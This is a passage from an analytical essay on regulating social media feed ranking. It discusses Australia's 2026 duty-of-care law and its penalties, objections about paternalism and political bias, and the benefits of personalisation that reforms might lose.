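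Companies must also carry out written risk assessments every year, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). The maximum penalty for breaching the duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. At Meta's second-quarter 2026 revenue rate, 5% of a year's turnover would be about US$12 billion. A court would set the actual amount, and large fines don't make it easier to prove that a particular ranking caused harm.

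### Paternalism, political bias and lost personalisation

Each of these interventions replaces some of what people click on with somebody's view of what they should see. Adults may reasonably resent that, especially when a company or a government decides. The objection is weaker against tools that let users state their own wishes, and very weak against a food bank that declines to post a humiliating photograph, since nobody is entitled to a particular charity's posts. It is strongest when a platform applies a quality score to everyone without telling them. Publishing the score's criteria and letting adults switch the score off would answer much of the objection, though people who switch it off may still pass false posts on to others.

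Platforms reply that people say they want feeds without algorithms but use them less. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) suggests that this lower use might be good for society. Neither argument shows which feed an individual user would prefer after trying both, which is a good reason to make it easy to choose a feed and switch back.

Political bias is a more serious worry, because a government or company could use vague standards to suppress its critics. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that Angus Taylor, Australia's opposition leader, called the new law a "blank check for political censorship", and that the US ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to remove lawful speech. Independent Australia's *Australia’s algorithm opt-out is a fight for freedom of choice* replies that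 the opt-out doesn't restrict what anyone can say. That is a good defence of the opt-out but not of the duty of care, under which a cautious company might well demote lawful posts to avoid a fine.

Leaving the ranking alone isn't politically neutral either. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X's ranked feed contained a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one did. A platform or regulator can at least test a quality score for bias by having people of different parties rate the same posts and comparing how often the score wrongly demotes each side's posts. Demoting more posts from one side wouldn't by itself prove bias, because that side may have posted more false claims.

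Personalisation also has benefits that a blunt reform would lose. It can connect someone with a rare illness to others who have it, and in Kalra's experiment in India it kept some toxic posts away from people who didn't react to them. A feed of followed accounts would lose less than the random posts in that experiment did, because it still reflects interests that people have chosen. But it would make accounts that nobody has recommended yet harder to find, and a new TikTok user who follows no one would have nothing to watch.
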